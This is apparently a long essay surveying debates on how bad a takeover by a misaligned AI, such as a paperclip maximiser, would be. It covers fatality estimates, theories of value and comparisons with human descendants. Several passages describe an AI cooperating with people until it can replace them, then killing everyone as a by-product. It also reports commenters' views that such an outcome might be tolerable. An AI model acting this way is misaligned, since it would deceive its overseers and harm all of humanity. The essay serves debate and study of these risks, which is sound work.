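Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs took over, he would expect about half of all people to die, and he puts the chance of complete extinction at 25 per cent. Much of his optimism comes from the 85 per cent chance he gives to the AIs having some small motive to keep people alive. John Clark Levin thinks people would fight back, so probably either few would die or everyone would.

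These arguments don't help with a strict paperclip maximiser, which cares only about clips and so lacks even a tiny preference for human survival. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of their industry. The maximiser also wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. If it could eventually use 10²⁰ stars, a trillionth of that would be 100 million stars' worth of paperclips.

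A maximiser might still keep people in case it meets aliens who would pay for their survival, a possibility that Greenblatt and Soares both consider. It would take the deal if it expected the payment to yield more clips than it could make from the resources used to keep people, though it could save material by storing detailed records of their brains instead of keeping the people themselves. The trade would require aliens who are kind, are rich enough to pay, and care about humans in particular. One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave such trade a probability of 5 to 10 per cent.

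A squiggle maximiser that came out of messy training might have other leftover preferences, and Christiano's argument would then apply to it. Almost everyone in this debate agrees about what a maximiser with no other preferences would do, but they disagree about whether a real AI would be like that.

### A maximiser that still needs people

A maximiser might treat people rather well until it was strong enough to do without them. The blogger jessicata argues this using another blogger's invention, an alien called Fnargl. Fnargl comes to Earth for a thousand years to collect as much gold as he can. Nobody can hurt him, and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers. He has no other special powers and can't even walk.

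Fnargl would do best by letting people run a normal economy and taxing it. If he sent everyone to the gold mines, nobody would be left to produce their food and shovels, or to design and build the mechanical excavators that would help them dig faster. He would want predictable taxes, and he would want fair courts because people who are squabbling or afraid of sudden death produce less. He would have no reason to censor the press, which couldn't harm him. As the thousand years came to an end, he would have less reason to be careful.

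jessicata finds milder versions of Fnargl everywhere. Bitcoin rewards people for solving pointless puzzles, and so encourages them to build better computers. People who study whole numbers for their own sake discovered mathematics that now protects bank transfers. A simple goal also helps people to work together, because everyone can judge a decision by the same standard. An early paperclip maximiser might likewise keep order, pay its suppliers and invest in schools.

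The arrangement lasts only while people are the best means available to the maximiser. jessicata makes this point herself and thinks that worries about automation are partly about the same thing, since companies may stop serving people once they no longer need human workers. The arrangement also makes a maximiser hard to recognise, because its goals will hardly look different from people's as long as both want steel, electricity and honest courts. The difference will show when the maximiser is strong enough to replace its workers, and by then it may be too late to object.

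### Metal loops or a society of machines

Arun thinks the usual picture of what comes afterwards, a universe of identical metal loops, leaves out the work of making them. Making paperclips on that scale would take enormous amounts of steel and energy, expeditions to other planets and a great deal of science. The machines might wonder whether they could reach iron beyond the solar system, or make more by fusing lighter elements, as stars do. They might need play and art to keep thinking creatively.

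Arun suggests that if all the machines ran the same software, they might cooperate almost perfectly. A central controller might also keep several kinds of machine, let them try different approaches and copy whatever worked. The machines could form lasting partnerships, and with them something that functioned like friendship or tribal hatred, whatever it felt like from the inside. Arun compares this with evolution, which in effect gave living things the single instruction to multiply, and which produced people, music and everything else we value.

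The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks. Many different creatures competed for billions of years, and no overseer removed the features that didn't help them reproduce. A central controller would have the motive and the ability to remove whatever didn't help make clips. Without a controller, the machines could vary more, but selection among them might then end paperclip production too. The maximiser would also run out of uses for science, because once it had found the best way to turn a star into clips, it could apply the same method to the next hundred billion stars without discovering anything.

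The two pictures could also describe the same universe at different times. A patient maximiser would fill space with probes, mines and computers while it expanded, and there might be no paperclips for billions of years. In the end it would turn nearly all of this equipment into clips.

### Whether the workers would feel anything

Barnett expects the machines to be conscious. Consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Many people believe that both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Most scientific and philosophical theories explain consciousness by the way a system processes information, and don't require it to be made of living cells. If any sufficiently complex mind is conscious, it might be hard to build an AI civilisation without consciousness.

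He also denies that an arbitrary goal would make the experience worthless. Longing for an expensive wristwatch is no more admirable than wanting to make a paperclip, but a person can still enjoy getting the watch. He thinks a paperclip maker could enjoy its work in the same way.

One of Barnett's readers traced the opposite view to Yudkowsky's idea of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal. On this account, humans happen to steer towards joy, curiosity and friendship, but an AI could steer very well without having any of them. Someone who accepts this won't find the argument from octopuses very persuasive. Octopuses and humans might both have become conscious for reasons to do with being animals, and "civilisation" might be the wrong word for one huge, unconscious planner and its tools.

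Neither side has decisive evidence. Barnett's argument holds only if efficient thinking requires consciousness, or at least produces it with little extra energy. If an unconscious design could do the same work with slightly less energy, a maximiser would choose it.

If the workers did feel something, it might be unpleasant. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay quoted a paper they had co-written on how a superintelligence might cause suffering on a vast scale. Pain is found across a wide range of animals, and an American scientific committee concluded in 2004 that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of it. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that built worker robots, or smaller programs to do part of its thinking, might give them something like pain for the same reason. These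 would be suffering subroutines, processes that suffer while they do useful work for a larger system.

Humans evolved to feel empathy, which puts some limit on what they do to one another. A single ruling AI would never have needed the cooperation of equals and might have no empathy. It would accept any amount of suffering that helped with its goal.

How many such processes there would be depends on what it takes to suffer. If a very simple program can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of model of oneself, they might be rare. Clever workers also might not need pain. A machine that can foresee that a furnace will melt it doesn't need to feel a burn to stay away, and people working hard towards a goal mostly try to avoid pain. The reader who explained Yudkowsky's picture thought fear and stress were more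 likely than pain to be useful to intelligent machines. The same reader pointed out that AIs would probably spend much more time producing than consuming. A paperclip maximiser hardly consumes anything, so nearly all the experience in its universe would be of work.

### Life elsewhere

If a nuclear war killed every human, plants and animals would probably return to the ruined cities, and any life on other planets would be unaffected. A paperclip maximiser, however, would go on using the sunlight and minerals that other living things need. One participant in the 2018 discussion therefore argued that an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than "blowing ourselves up with nukes" if valuable alien life could exist in the part of the universe our machines can reach.

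Aliens could lose their future in more than one way. If the maximiser reached a planet that already had a civilisation, it would treat that civilisation much as it had treated us. Perhaps far more often, it would reach planets where life was simple or hadn't yet begun. Using those planets would kill nobody, but it would prevent anyone from evolving there.

Aliens with technology as good as the maximiser's could defend themselves, and it might then have to bargain with them or stop at their border. How much alien life it would displace depends on how common life is and on how many civilisations start early enough to defend themselves. If we are alone in the reachable universe and no other life would ever have arisen there, it would displace none.

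### How much the by-products would amount to

Christiano grants that an AI's products might be conscious and have worthwhile experiences, but he still expects too little value to matter, "because no one is optimizing for it". A critic of Barnett's similarly argues that someone who wanted to create good lives could fit far more of them into a computer than would arise by accident in computers busy with something else.

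A simple fraction shows what each side has to assume. Let s be the share of the universe's resources that goes into running minds. Let v be the average value that those minds produce from each unit of resources, compared with the most that anyone could produce from it. The value of the by-products, as a fraction of the greatest possible value, is then

s × v

Neither Christiano nor Barnett gives figures, but hypothetical ones can illustrate each view. If minds used 1 per cent of the resources and produced a thousandth of the value possible with them, the total would be 0.01 × 0.001, or a thousandth of 1 per cent, of all possible value, and Christiano would be right that hardly anything had been saved. If minds used half the resources and produced half the value possible with them, the total would be 25 per cent.

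The maximiser's goal would push s down. Matter used for computers can't be used for paperclips, so it would run no more minds than it needed, switch them off while it waited, and dismantle most of them at the end. Its goal also gives no general reason to expect a high v, since it would design its workers to be fast and reliable and make them happy only if that improved their work. Barnett would get a large fraction only if useful thinking were nearly always conscious and nearly always felt good, and if the machines kept thinking for most of the universe's history.

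That is easier to believe of the AIs he has in mind, which might pursue their goals partly because doing so made them feel good. An AI that wanted its own satisfaction would have a reason to keep itself running and to make the satisfaction more intense. It would be optimising for good experience, at least its own, so Christiano's objection would no longer apply. But it wouldn't be a paperclip maximiser, because a strict maximiser would give up all its satisfaction for one more clip.

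Barnett also questions how good the future would be if people controlled their AIs. He expects people to spend most of their wealth on themselves, with little thought for filling the universe with good lives. If they devoted 1 per cent of the universe's resources to the best possible lives and got nothing of value from the rest, they would achieve 1 per cent of the possible value. A maximiser would achieve the same if its minds used a tenth of the resources and produced a tenth of the value those resources could. His critic thinks this gives too little weight to the people who would deliberately use their share to create good lives, since even a small share could produce a great deal if used well.

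If the workers suffered more than they enjoyed, v would be negative, and a larger workforce would make things worse. Even a tiny fraction matters at this scale, because a thousandth of 1 per cent of what a galaxy of 100 billion stars could hold is equivalent to a million stars devoted entirely to the best possible lives. Even on figures that suit Christiano, the by-products could contain far more happiness than there has ever been on Earth, or far more misery if v were negative by the same amount.

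## How much is lost under different theories of value

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has turned nearly all the matter it could reach into paperclips. Every human is dead, and a few machines remain to guard the paperclips. This is probably far worse than a universe full of flourishing people, but it may be only slightly better or worse than an empty one. People who agree about every physical detail can still disagree about how bad it is, because they have different views about what makes anything good.

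### Killing everyone and wasting the universe

The maximiser kills everybody and then uses the universe for something worthless. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *Being nicer than Clippy* that people often lump these two wrongs together as the AI having "the wrong values". Killing, stealing and overthrowing governments break rules that nearly every society has, and most people accept using force against anyone who does these things. The same rules restrict waste much less.

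Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and store them in garages or, if they are rich, warehouses. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He thinks that someone who woke up among peaceful paperclip makers, who had no suffering and little happiness, should probably leave most of their civilisation as it was, even with the power to take it over. This tolerance is easiest when the sect uses only its own property. Nobody owns the distant galaxies yet, so we can't use property rights to decide whether it matters what becomes of them.

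Almost everyone condemns the killing. Even the commenter who wrote in 2018 that paperclip maximisers were "not really that bad" called the killing very bad and strongly preferred that it not happen. The commenter disagrees with other people about what comes afterwards.

In a LessWrong discussion, *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a user called DataPacRat asked readers to choose between two universes in which all other life has died. A thinking paperclip maximiser survives in one and dies in the other. Everyone else is dead in both, so readers could judge the maximiser's value apart from the harm of the killing. Some preferred the maximiser, some preferred nothing, and some couldn't see a difference. One preferred the maximiser to a bacterium and probably to a population of trilobites, but not to australopithecines, the early relatives of humans. Another thought the answer depended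 on the theory of value, and that a maximiser might do fairly well on several.

### Pleasure and pain

Hedonists think that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Paperclips feel neither, so to a hedonist they are worth nothing in themselves, and any value in the outcome comes from what the machines felt. If the machines felt nothing, the outcome is no better or worse than an empty universe, and if they suffered more than they enjoyed, it is worse.

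For a hedonist who adds up everyone's pleasure, the deaths of people now alive are a tiny part of the harm. Nearly all of it is the pleasure that the maximiser's matter could otherwise have produced. The world's eight billion people have perhaps 40 years left each, or 320 billion years of life altogether. A galaxy of 100 billion stars, with ten billion people living around each, would contain about three billion times as much life in a single year.

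Carlsmith observes that a strict utilitarian with enough power would also kill everyone, at least in theory. Human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, and their atoms could be turned into hedonium, an imagined material that produces as much pleasure as possible. A hedonist of this kind objects to what the maximiser makes but has little objection to its methods. Most people find that hard to accept, which gives them a reason to doubt that pleasure is all that matters.

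### Satisfied preferences

Others think that value consists in beings getting what they want. This theory is the most favourable to the maximiser, which wanted paperclips and got an enormous number of them. But anyone weighing its satisfaction against the frustrated wishes of eight billion people has to decide how to count that satisfaction.

If each agent counts once, eight billion people have lost and only one agent, the AI, has got what it wanted. But if the maximiser runs as a trillion separate controllers with the same goal, and each controller counts, the satisfied agents outnumber the dead by 125 to one, although the only difference is how the AI arranged its software. A commenter called tailcalled raised a similar problem with Carlsmith's proposal to respect the boundaries of agents with different values. Someone could claim almost any amount of respect by running huge numbers of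 copies of the simplest entity that qualified for it.

Weighing preferences by their strength doesn't solve the problem, because two agents' scores have no common unit. If we multiplied the maximiser's score for every outcome by a million, it would make all the same choices. One remedy is to put each agent on a scale from 0, for the worst outcome it could face, to 1, for the best. A maximiser that has used all the matter within its reach then scores about 1, and counts for no more than one contented person. But a score that rises with every clip has no best outcome unless we count only outcomes that are physically possible. If 1 stood for an infinite number of clips instead, the maximiser's score would be 0.

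One participant in DataPacRat's discussion suggested that if unmet desires count against an outcome, the maximiser's unmet desires might even outweigh the ones it had met, because it would still want to convert regions it could never reach.

The maximiser might also be unconscious. Barnett thinks that consciousness shouldn't matter much to someone who cares about preferences. But a chess program also pursues a goal, and hardly anyone thinks that winning is good for the program. Anyone who thinks it is good to satisfy an unconscious maximiser's preferences needs to explain how this differs from letting the chess program win. The maximiser may be cleverer or plan further ahead, but it isn't obvious why that should make its success good for anyone.

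Carlsmith rejects the view that only preferences matter, partly because of paperclip maximisers and partly because of sadists, who want other people to be in pain. He still thinks a decent person gives some weight to what others want, and helps them on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice. Tamsin Leake, another commenter on his essay, would like a maximiser to have some paperclips, but not as many as it could get by killing everyone. On this moderate view, satisfying the maximiser has some value, but far less than a universe has.

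### Several goods at once

Most people value love, knowledge, freedom and beauty as well as pleasure and getting what they want. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He would welcome a future that didn't look human, even a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value, and that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't share it.

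He supports this by imagining minds that each lack one human value. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best experience and replay it for ever. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might feel for ever that it had just made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third mind might make real discoveries but have no experience of making them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. A reference entry, *complexity of value*, compares this with dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90 per cent like your friend.

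Whether value is fragile in this way depends on how the different goods combine. Suppose there are ten of them, and a future scores between 0 and 1 on each. They might add together or multiply:

V = g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀

V = g₁ × g₂ × … × g₁₀

A future that is perfect except that it lacks one of ten equally weighted goods keeps nine tenths of its value if the goods add, and none if they multiply. A future that scores 0.9 on all ten also keeps nine tenths if they add, but only about 35 per cent if they multiply. Yudkowsky's position mixes the two views, because he thinks losing any one of several goods would ruin everything but doesn't claim this for all goods.

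Multiplication seems right for consciousness, because joy can't exist unless someone feels it. It is less convincing for variety. If a wonderful day, with friends and real discoveries, repeated for ever, it is hard to see how the second day could make the first one worthless. It seems more natural to say that repeats add less than the original did. If they add nothing, a universe of repeats is worth one wonderful day, which is almost nothing compared with what was possible, and Yudkowsky is right. If each repeat is worth a tenth as much as a new day, the universe keeps a tenth of its value. A hedonist would say that each repeat is as good as the first day, so no value is lost.

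The paperclip universe does badly on either formula, because it lacks nearly all of these goods. Someone can therefore think paperclips worthless without believing that value is fragile. Fragility matters for near misses, such as an AI that had learned most of what people care about but not all of it. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues against a dichotomous view of how good futures can be. If it is right, a near miss might still be fairly good.

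### Whether a maximiser would get bored

Critics of the boredom example say that an AI would acquire boredom without anyone's help. Any agent that wants to do well has to divide its effort between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one, because if it never looks, it will be stuck with the method it has. On this view, boredom is just a good way of deciding when to try something else, and a superintelligence would have a better version than ours.

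Yudkowsky answers this in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He agrees that a maximiser would explore, but only while exploring led to more paperclips. Suppose a search takes resources that could have made 1,000 clips, and has a one in ten chance of finding a method that gets 1 per cent more clips from the same wire. With a trillion clips left to make, the search gains a billion on average. With fewer than a million left, it loses clips on average. Once the maximiser has found the best method that physics allows, further searching gains nothing. Humans inherited their curiosity because exploring helped their ancestors, but they want new things even when those things are of no further use.

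The maximiser's searches might not produce the kind of novelty people like, either. Yudkowsky notes that people don't tire of living under the same laws of physics, and that slightly different colours don't make an old level of *Super Mario Brothers* new. People want novelty at a level between these two, where they can learn something. A machine that tested a million furnace temperatures would be exploring efficiently, but its tests would offer about as little of this novelty as the recoloured level.

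One critic said that fruit flies and coastguard crews both search in a pattern of many short moves and a few long ones because it is mathematically the best way to search. This may be true, but it seems to support Yudkowsky, because a coastguard crew searches in order to find the boat and stops when it does. The critic also suggested that filling the universe with paperclips might involve mathematical problems that no single procedure can solve in every case, so a maximiser would never run out of interesting work. Another participant replied that such results concern problems in general, and that an engineer can often solve or avoid the particular cases that come up.

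The same participant drew on games, where variety tends to disappear as players approach perfect play. Computers have worked out perfect play for some chess endings, and the winning moves often make no sense to people. *Elden Ring*, a video game meant to challenge even experts for hours, can be finished in under seven minutes by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot to exploit errors in the program. Such a trick is interesting to discover once, but a maximiser would then repeat it for billions of years.

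Rivals could keep a maximiser inventive for longer. *The Last Paperclip*, a short story, tries to make the best case that a superintelligent AI is good enough if we only ask it to be interesting. In a discussion of the story, its author argued that a maximiser would have to stay intelligent if other intelligent beings filled most of the space it could reach. That seems right, but the interest would then come mainly from the rivals, and there are none left in the outcome we are assuming.

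Slimepriestess, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, objects to the choice of paperclips. She says they are a kind of "anti-art", like tyres or bank statements, and make every unfamiliar goal look empty. She suspects that novelty is part of being an agent, and that we would usually find something to admire in an alien mind's creations, as people who don't collect stamps can in a stamp collection. She also imagines AIs for whom each paperclip is unique and stands for a moment in their lives. Such an AI would refuse to swap one special clip for two plain ones, so it wouldn't be a paperclip maximiser. Her objection is a fair warning against treating all unfamiliar goals as equally empty, but it doesn't make the maximiser's own universe any better.

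People also vary in how much novelty they want. Readers of *In Praise of Boredom* mentioned people who are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and players who still enjoy *Mario Kart* after thousands of races. One asked whether eating strawberries every six months really gets worse. These examples suggest that a future with too little variety would be a partial loss for many people rather than a total one, though they don't show that an AI would value variety.

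### Three perspectives on alignment

Barnett compares three views about whose interests matter and asks what each implies about two responses to the danger: alignment work, which tries to make AIs share human preferences, and delaying advanced AI.

| What matters most | Alignment work | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The total welfare of all beings, now and in future | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
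| The survival of the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses any real risk to the species |
| People alive now or in roughly the next century | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

Barnett argues that alignment may be neutral for someone who cares about total welfare. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave the universe empty, but unaligned AIs would probably build a civilisation, whose members might be conscious and get what they wanted. He also doubts that people would use the universe as a utilitarian would like. For example, they protect wild habitats where data centres could run vast numbers of conscious AIs.

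This verdict is about the AIs Barnett expects people to build and doesn't apply to a universe of paperclips. If hardly any minds remain, a utilitarian should consider the maximiser about as bad as the asteroid, and work that prevented it would be extremely valuable.

One reader also questioned the verdict for unaligned AIs in general. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. If human society gives each of the thousand an equal say, utilitarians control a thousandth of the resources. An AI with values picked at random from the million would, on average, give utilitarianism a millionth. Utilitarianism would therefore get a thousand times more resources under human control, even though most humans aren't utilitarians. The numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on some people already holding the view.

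For someone who values the human species in itself, our outcome is a complete loss that no number of happy machines could make up for. Barnett thinks this view unfairly favours one species. Its defenders could reply that people may value their own species as they value their own family, but they would still have to say what about the species is worth preserving. The 2018 commenter suspected that an AI whose only goal was to preserve humanity would keep people unconscious in sealed containers spread across the universe. Hardly anyone would call that a success, even though the species would be as safe as possible.

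Someone who cares only about people now alive would find the paperclip universe terrible because of the eight billion deaths, and wouldn't care what happened to the stars. Barnett has some sympathy with this view, and he doesn't think everyone dying at once would be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades, so he takes the harm of delay seriously. Suppose waiting a century for a cure for ageing would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, this would save 80 million of the people now alive, but nearly all eight billion would have died by the end of the century. Someone who cared only about present people would therefore refuse the delay, though someone concerned mainly with the species might accept it.

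The figure of one in three comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones, and it depends on how much extra income improves a life. Suppose living at today's income is worth 6 points and being dead is worth 0. If each doubling of income adds about 0.7 points, an AI that made everyone 20 times richer would raise the score to 9. The highest acceptable risk of death would then be one in three, because two thirds of 9 is 6. But if no income could raise the score above 7, the highest acceptable risk would be one in seven. Jones finds that people might accept large risks even in that case if AI also helped them live much longer.

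### A permanent mark on the universe

Without appealing to any of these theories, the 2018 commenter wrote that, even if humanity were extinct, they could be happy that it had left "a permanent mark on the universe". They thought humanity would disappear sooner or later anyway, and that this was "not the worst way to go".

Christiano replied that most people prefer a universe of varied, conscious beings having fun to one full of identical paperclips. The commenter agreed, but said Christiano was wrongly treating being happy with either of two outcomes as having no preference between them. For example, someone can be pleased with a silver medal and still have wanted the gold.

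The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't settle how hard people should try to avoid the paperclips, which depends on the size of the gap between the outcomes. Christiano suggested a scale from extinction to flourishing. If extinction is 0, flourishing is 100 and the paperclip universe is 50, then becoming paperclips loses half as much as extinction would, and avoiding it is nearly as important. The commenter answered that the paperclip universe might instead be at 99, which would make it pretty good. Christiano accepted that paperclips were better than extinction, so the remaining dispute was over how much better. We can't place an outcome on the scale just by knowing that someone would be content with it.

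A permanent mark would have to be worth a great deal to bring the paperclip universe anywhere near 99. Another reader asked why anyone would value a mark that no one would ever see, and said they had never heard of a person caring what the world would be like after everyone had died.

Some people care what exists even if nobody will ever see it. In DataPacRat's discussion, one participant chose the maximiser because paperclips are a human invention and would be a memorial to humanity that might last as long as the universe. They admitted that they might be confused, since they were making an aesthetic choice about a universe they could never observe. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one beautiful and one a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. He later thought that nothing is good in itself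 unless it involves some consciousness.

Another participant in the paperclipper discussion proposed a harder test, which compares two lifeless planets that look the same from outside. One has copies of every museum and library on Earth buried at its centre, where nobody will ever find them. DataPacRat thought the buried collection added nothing. Someone else would choose the planet with the collection, but wouldn't pay five dollars for the difference. If hidden copies of every museum and library are worth less than five dollars, it is hard to see why a galaxy of paperclips would be worth much more.

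The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a better account of why people care about what happens after they die in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death, and then that nobody dies early but no more children are born. He thinks that in either case many people would lose interest in much of what they do, from cancer research to writing books. This suggests that in some ways we depend more on the survival of people we will never meet than on our own.

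Scheffler's argument supports the commenter in one respect, because it shows that people reasonably care about things they won't be there to see. But in his examples they care that others will go on living and finding things worthwhile. A researcher, for example, hopes that someone will use the cure. A universe of paperclips has no one to use it, so for Scheffler's purposes the maximiser is no better than the asteroid.

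Humanity has also left marks already. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, are travelling through interstellar space and could last for a billion years or more. They carry recordings of human music and greetings in 55 languages, which hold more information about us than paperclips would. If a lasting sign that people had existed were enough, we would already have one, so the commenter would have to value the size of the mark. It isn't clear why a trillion identical clips should be a better memorial than one. A squiggle maximiser wouldn't even leave a recognisable memorial, because nobody ever designed or used the pattern it made.

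When pressed, the commenter gave a different reason. They said the paperclip maximiser does not die but "flourishes", and they valued its flourishing only a little less than that of humanity's distant descendants. The maximiser would then be there to see the mark, but it would hardly admire it. It would melt down a museum for its steel, and keep a record of the contents only if the record might help it make more clips.

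The commenter also said that they wouldn't care whether the maximiser suffered, and thought they might even prefer trillions of humans in the worst possible pain to extinction in a nuclear war. If what matters is that something of us continues, that preference is hard to avoid, since people in agony preserve more of us than paperclips do. Most people would choose extinction, which suggests that they care much more about what the future is like for those who live in it than about whether something of us survives.

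## Comparison with AI successors and our own distant descendants

The 2018 commenter defended paperclips partly by arguing that humanity won't last in its present form anyway. "Unless we really work for it", they said, our descendants a million years from now won't call themselves humans or share our values. The commenter saw little reason to expect to find those descendants' values less ridiculous than maximising paperclips. Someone content to leave the universe to such descendants should then be almost as content to leave it to a maximiser.

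### Strange means and strange ends

Another participant replied that this confuses what people want with how they get it. Our descendants would probably still want happiness, love, truth and beauty, but they might pursue them in ways we couldn't follow. They might lose interest in the Mona Lisa and admire arrangements of atoms in 11 dimensions, or give up sex because merging two minds was more intimate. A cave dweller would find us just as puzzling, and would think we were starving because we don't hunt or gather, and homeless because we have no caves. Once they understood farms and houses, they would see that we have more of what they wanted themselves. But understanding a galaxy of paperclips wouldn't reconcile them to it, because it wouldn't provide what they wanted.

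The same participant thought that even opposed moral codes can serve the same ends. People in a society without contraception or a cure for venereal disease have good reason to fear casual sex and may come to condemn it as wrong in itself, while people in a society with both may see little harm in it. The two societies would disagree bitterly even though both want pleasure and health.

The commenter answered that we differ from cave dwellers far less than the minds that might follow genetic engineering or uploading (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer) would differ from us. Ordinary evolution might also change us a good deal in a million years, because life in a civilisation favours different traits from life in a cave. The commenter didn't think anyone had a strong argument about whether a mind that grew up as an upload, in surroundings quite unlike ours, would keep our values.

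The other participant thought there was one. Evolution built our deepest wants into us, and some are extremely old. Nearly all animals try to stay alive, and social species want company. Maiasaura, a dinosaur that lived 76 million years ago, had relationships we would recognise, so it seems unlikely that another million years would end them. The commenter pointed out that uploads don't reproduce sexually, and that this is only one of many ways they differ from us more than we differ from a dinosaur.

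That is a fair answer to the argument from dinosaurs, because dinosaurs had to find mates and raise young and software doesn't. But an upload would begin with human wants, and it would presumably have some say in how it changed. A parent who loves their children wouldn't choose an edit that removed the love. Uploads' wants could still drift, especially if the ones that copied themselves most came to outnumber the rest. Even so, the commenter needs to show more than that our descendants will be very different from us, because a mind that had forgotten sex and cared only for 11-dimensional sculpture would still be there to enjoy the sculpture.

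### Hanson on change without AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the strange descendants may arrive much sooner. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that culture can shape people in very different ways, that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At 50 times the present speed, 20 years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now, and a million years' worth would take 20,000. Our descendants would soon be "unaligned" with us even if nobody built an AI. They would be more powerful than us, and some of us might still be alive and come into conflict with them.

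Hanson compares this with the story in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He doubts it matters much that the AI is made of metal and mathematics. The story also assumes faster change, which he finds implausible. He concedes that a single AI would be less likely than a world of new minds to respect the property of people it had outgrown. Without such an AI, older people might at least retire and live on their investments, though Hanson calls this far from assured. One of his readers complained that he had not listed the death of all humans among the differences.

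In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange about value change between Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace. Hanson says that farming once pushed people towards hierarchy and obedience, and that as wealth has eased the pressure, we have partly returned to foragers' values. He says we are still extreme farmers at work, but at home we like democracy, travel and art. His most confident prediction is only that our descendants will suit their circumstances. Grace says she wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, but she would mind losing the wish to have food she enjoys. When Hanson asks what change would worry her, she suggests AIs that just want to make a profit, and he replies that people already want that.

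They do want profit, but they want other things too, and usually want the profit in order to buy them. An AI that wanted only profit would be Christiano's automated PepsiCo. Hanson's history also gives some support to the other side. If people returned to forager values when they could afford to, they had presumably kept some of those values through thousands of years of farming. That looks more like people keeping their ends as conditions changed than like a drift towards paperclips.

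Even if Hanson is right that our descendants' world will be worthless by our standards, that would be an odd reason to accept a world of paperclips. Carlsmith observes that it would instead give anyone who cares about the future a reason to steer human change more carefully.

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of whatever produced them. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad we hadn't prevented them, but that wouldn't show we had been right to let them exist. He thinks it more useful to ask whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood us fully. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, its abolition was progress by Aristotle's own standards. But Hanson doesn't think reasoning explains much of the change in values since then. If he's right, the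 Greeks might have remained horrified by us even with full understanding, and it isn't clear why their example should reassure us. Carlsmith still thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort about trying to control what later generations will value.

### Treating AIs as outsiders

Hanson attributes people's fearing AIs more than they fear their own descendants to "othering", which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination. After recording conversations with more than a dozen people who disagreed about AI risk, he concluded in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation of their disagreement was how much each person "othered" the AIs.

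In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a 2023 essay in Quillette, Robin Hanson argues that AIs won't be as foreign as people expect. He thinks companies will build AIs that think and act roughly as humans do, because they will want them to fit into jobs designed for humans. He admits that the resemblance won't be exact, but adds that people also think only roughly like one another.

Hanson doesn't count on the AIs being kind. He says economists think people seldom rob one another mostly because they fear punishment and disapproval, rather than out of altruism. Working adults could kill all retirees and take their savings, but they don't, partly because they fear that a successful grab would make the next one easier and that they might be its victims. He expects similar fears to restrain a coalition of AIs. He also warns that if people enslave AIs that can resent it, a revolt could cause great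 destruction and "poison our relations with our AI descendants".

The example of retired people shows a weakness in the argument. Workers expect to grow old, so they have a personal interest in protecting pensioners, but no AI will become human. An older AI might worry that newer ones would treat it as it had treated us, which would give it some reason for restraint. Carlsmith objects more generally that laws protect the weak only while someone strong enough enforces them. If AIs had nearly all the power, humans could hardly threaten to punish them. An AI could also do an accountant's work without loving music, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that can do human jobs to AIs that have human values.

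One reader suggested that Hanson imagines AIs as beings with their own beliefs, attitudes and styles of thought, much like foreigners, while his opponents imagine something more like automated factories that keep building self-driving cars after everyone who could ride in them has died. If so, favouritism towards one's own side is a poor explanation of their disagreement, because people who would welcome strange foreigners could still object to the factories.

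Christiano disagrees with much of this, but he has put Hanson's side sympathetically in the discussion of Nate Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He attributes the view to Hanson and to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. On this view, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and humans would naturally prefer to get their own way. But they shouldn't keep AIs as slaves for ever to make sure of it, since they wouldn't want that if the positions were reversed. People today have benefited from earlier changes in values that their ancestors may not have wanted. Paperclips are also a misleading example on this view, because the distrust of AIs they create depends on assuming that whatever AIs make will be sterile.

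### Machines as offspring

*Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, treats intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. According to Pressman, Moravec thinks we should be indifferent to whether they replace us, because natural selection will push human and machine minds towards the same best design. On this view, minds like ours will exist only briefly whether or not machines replace us.

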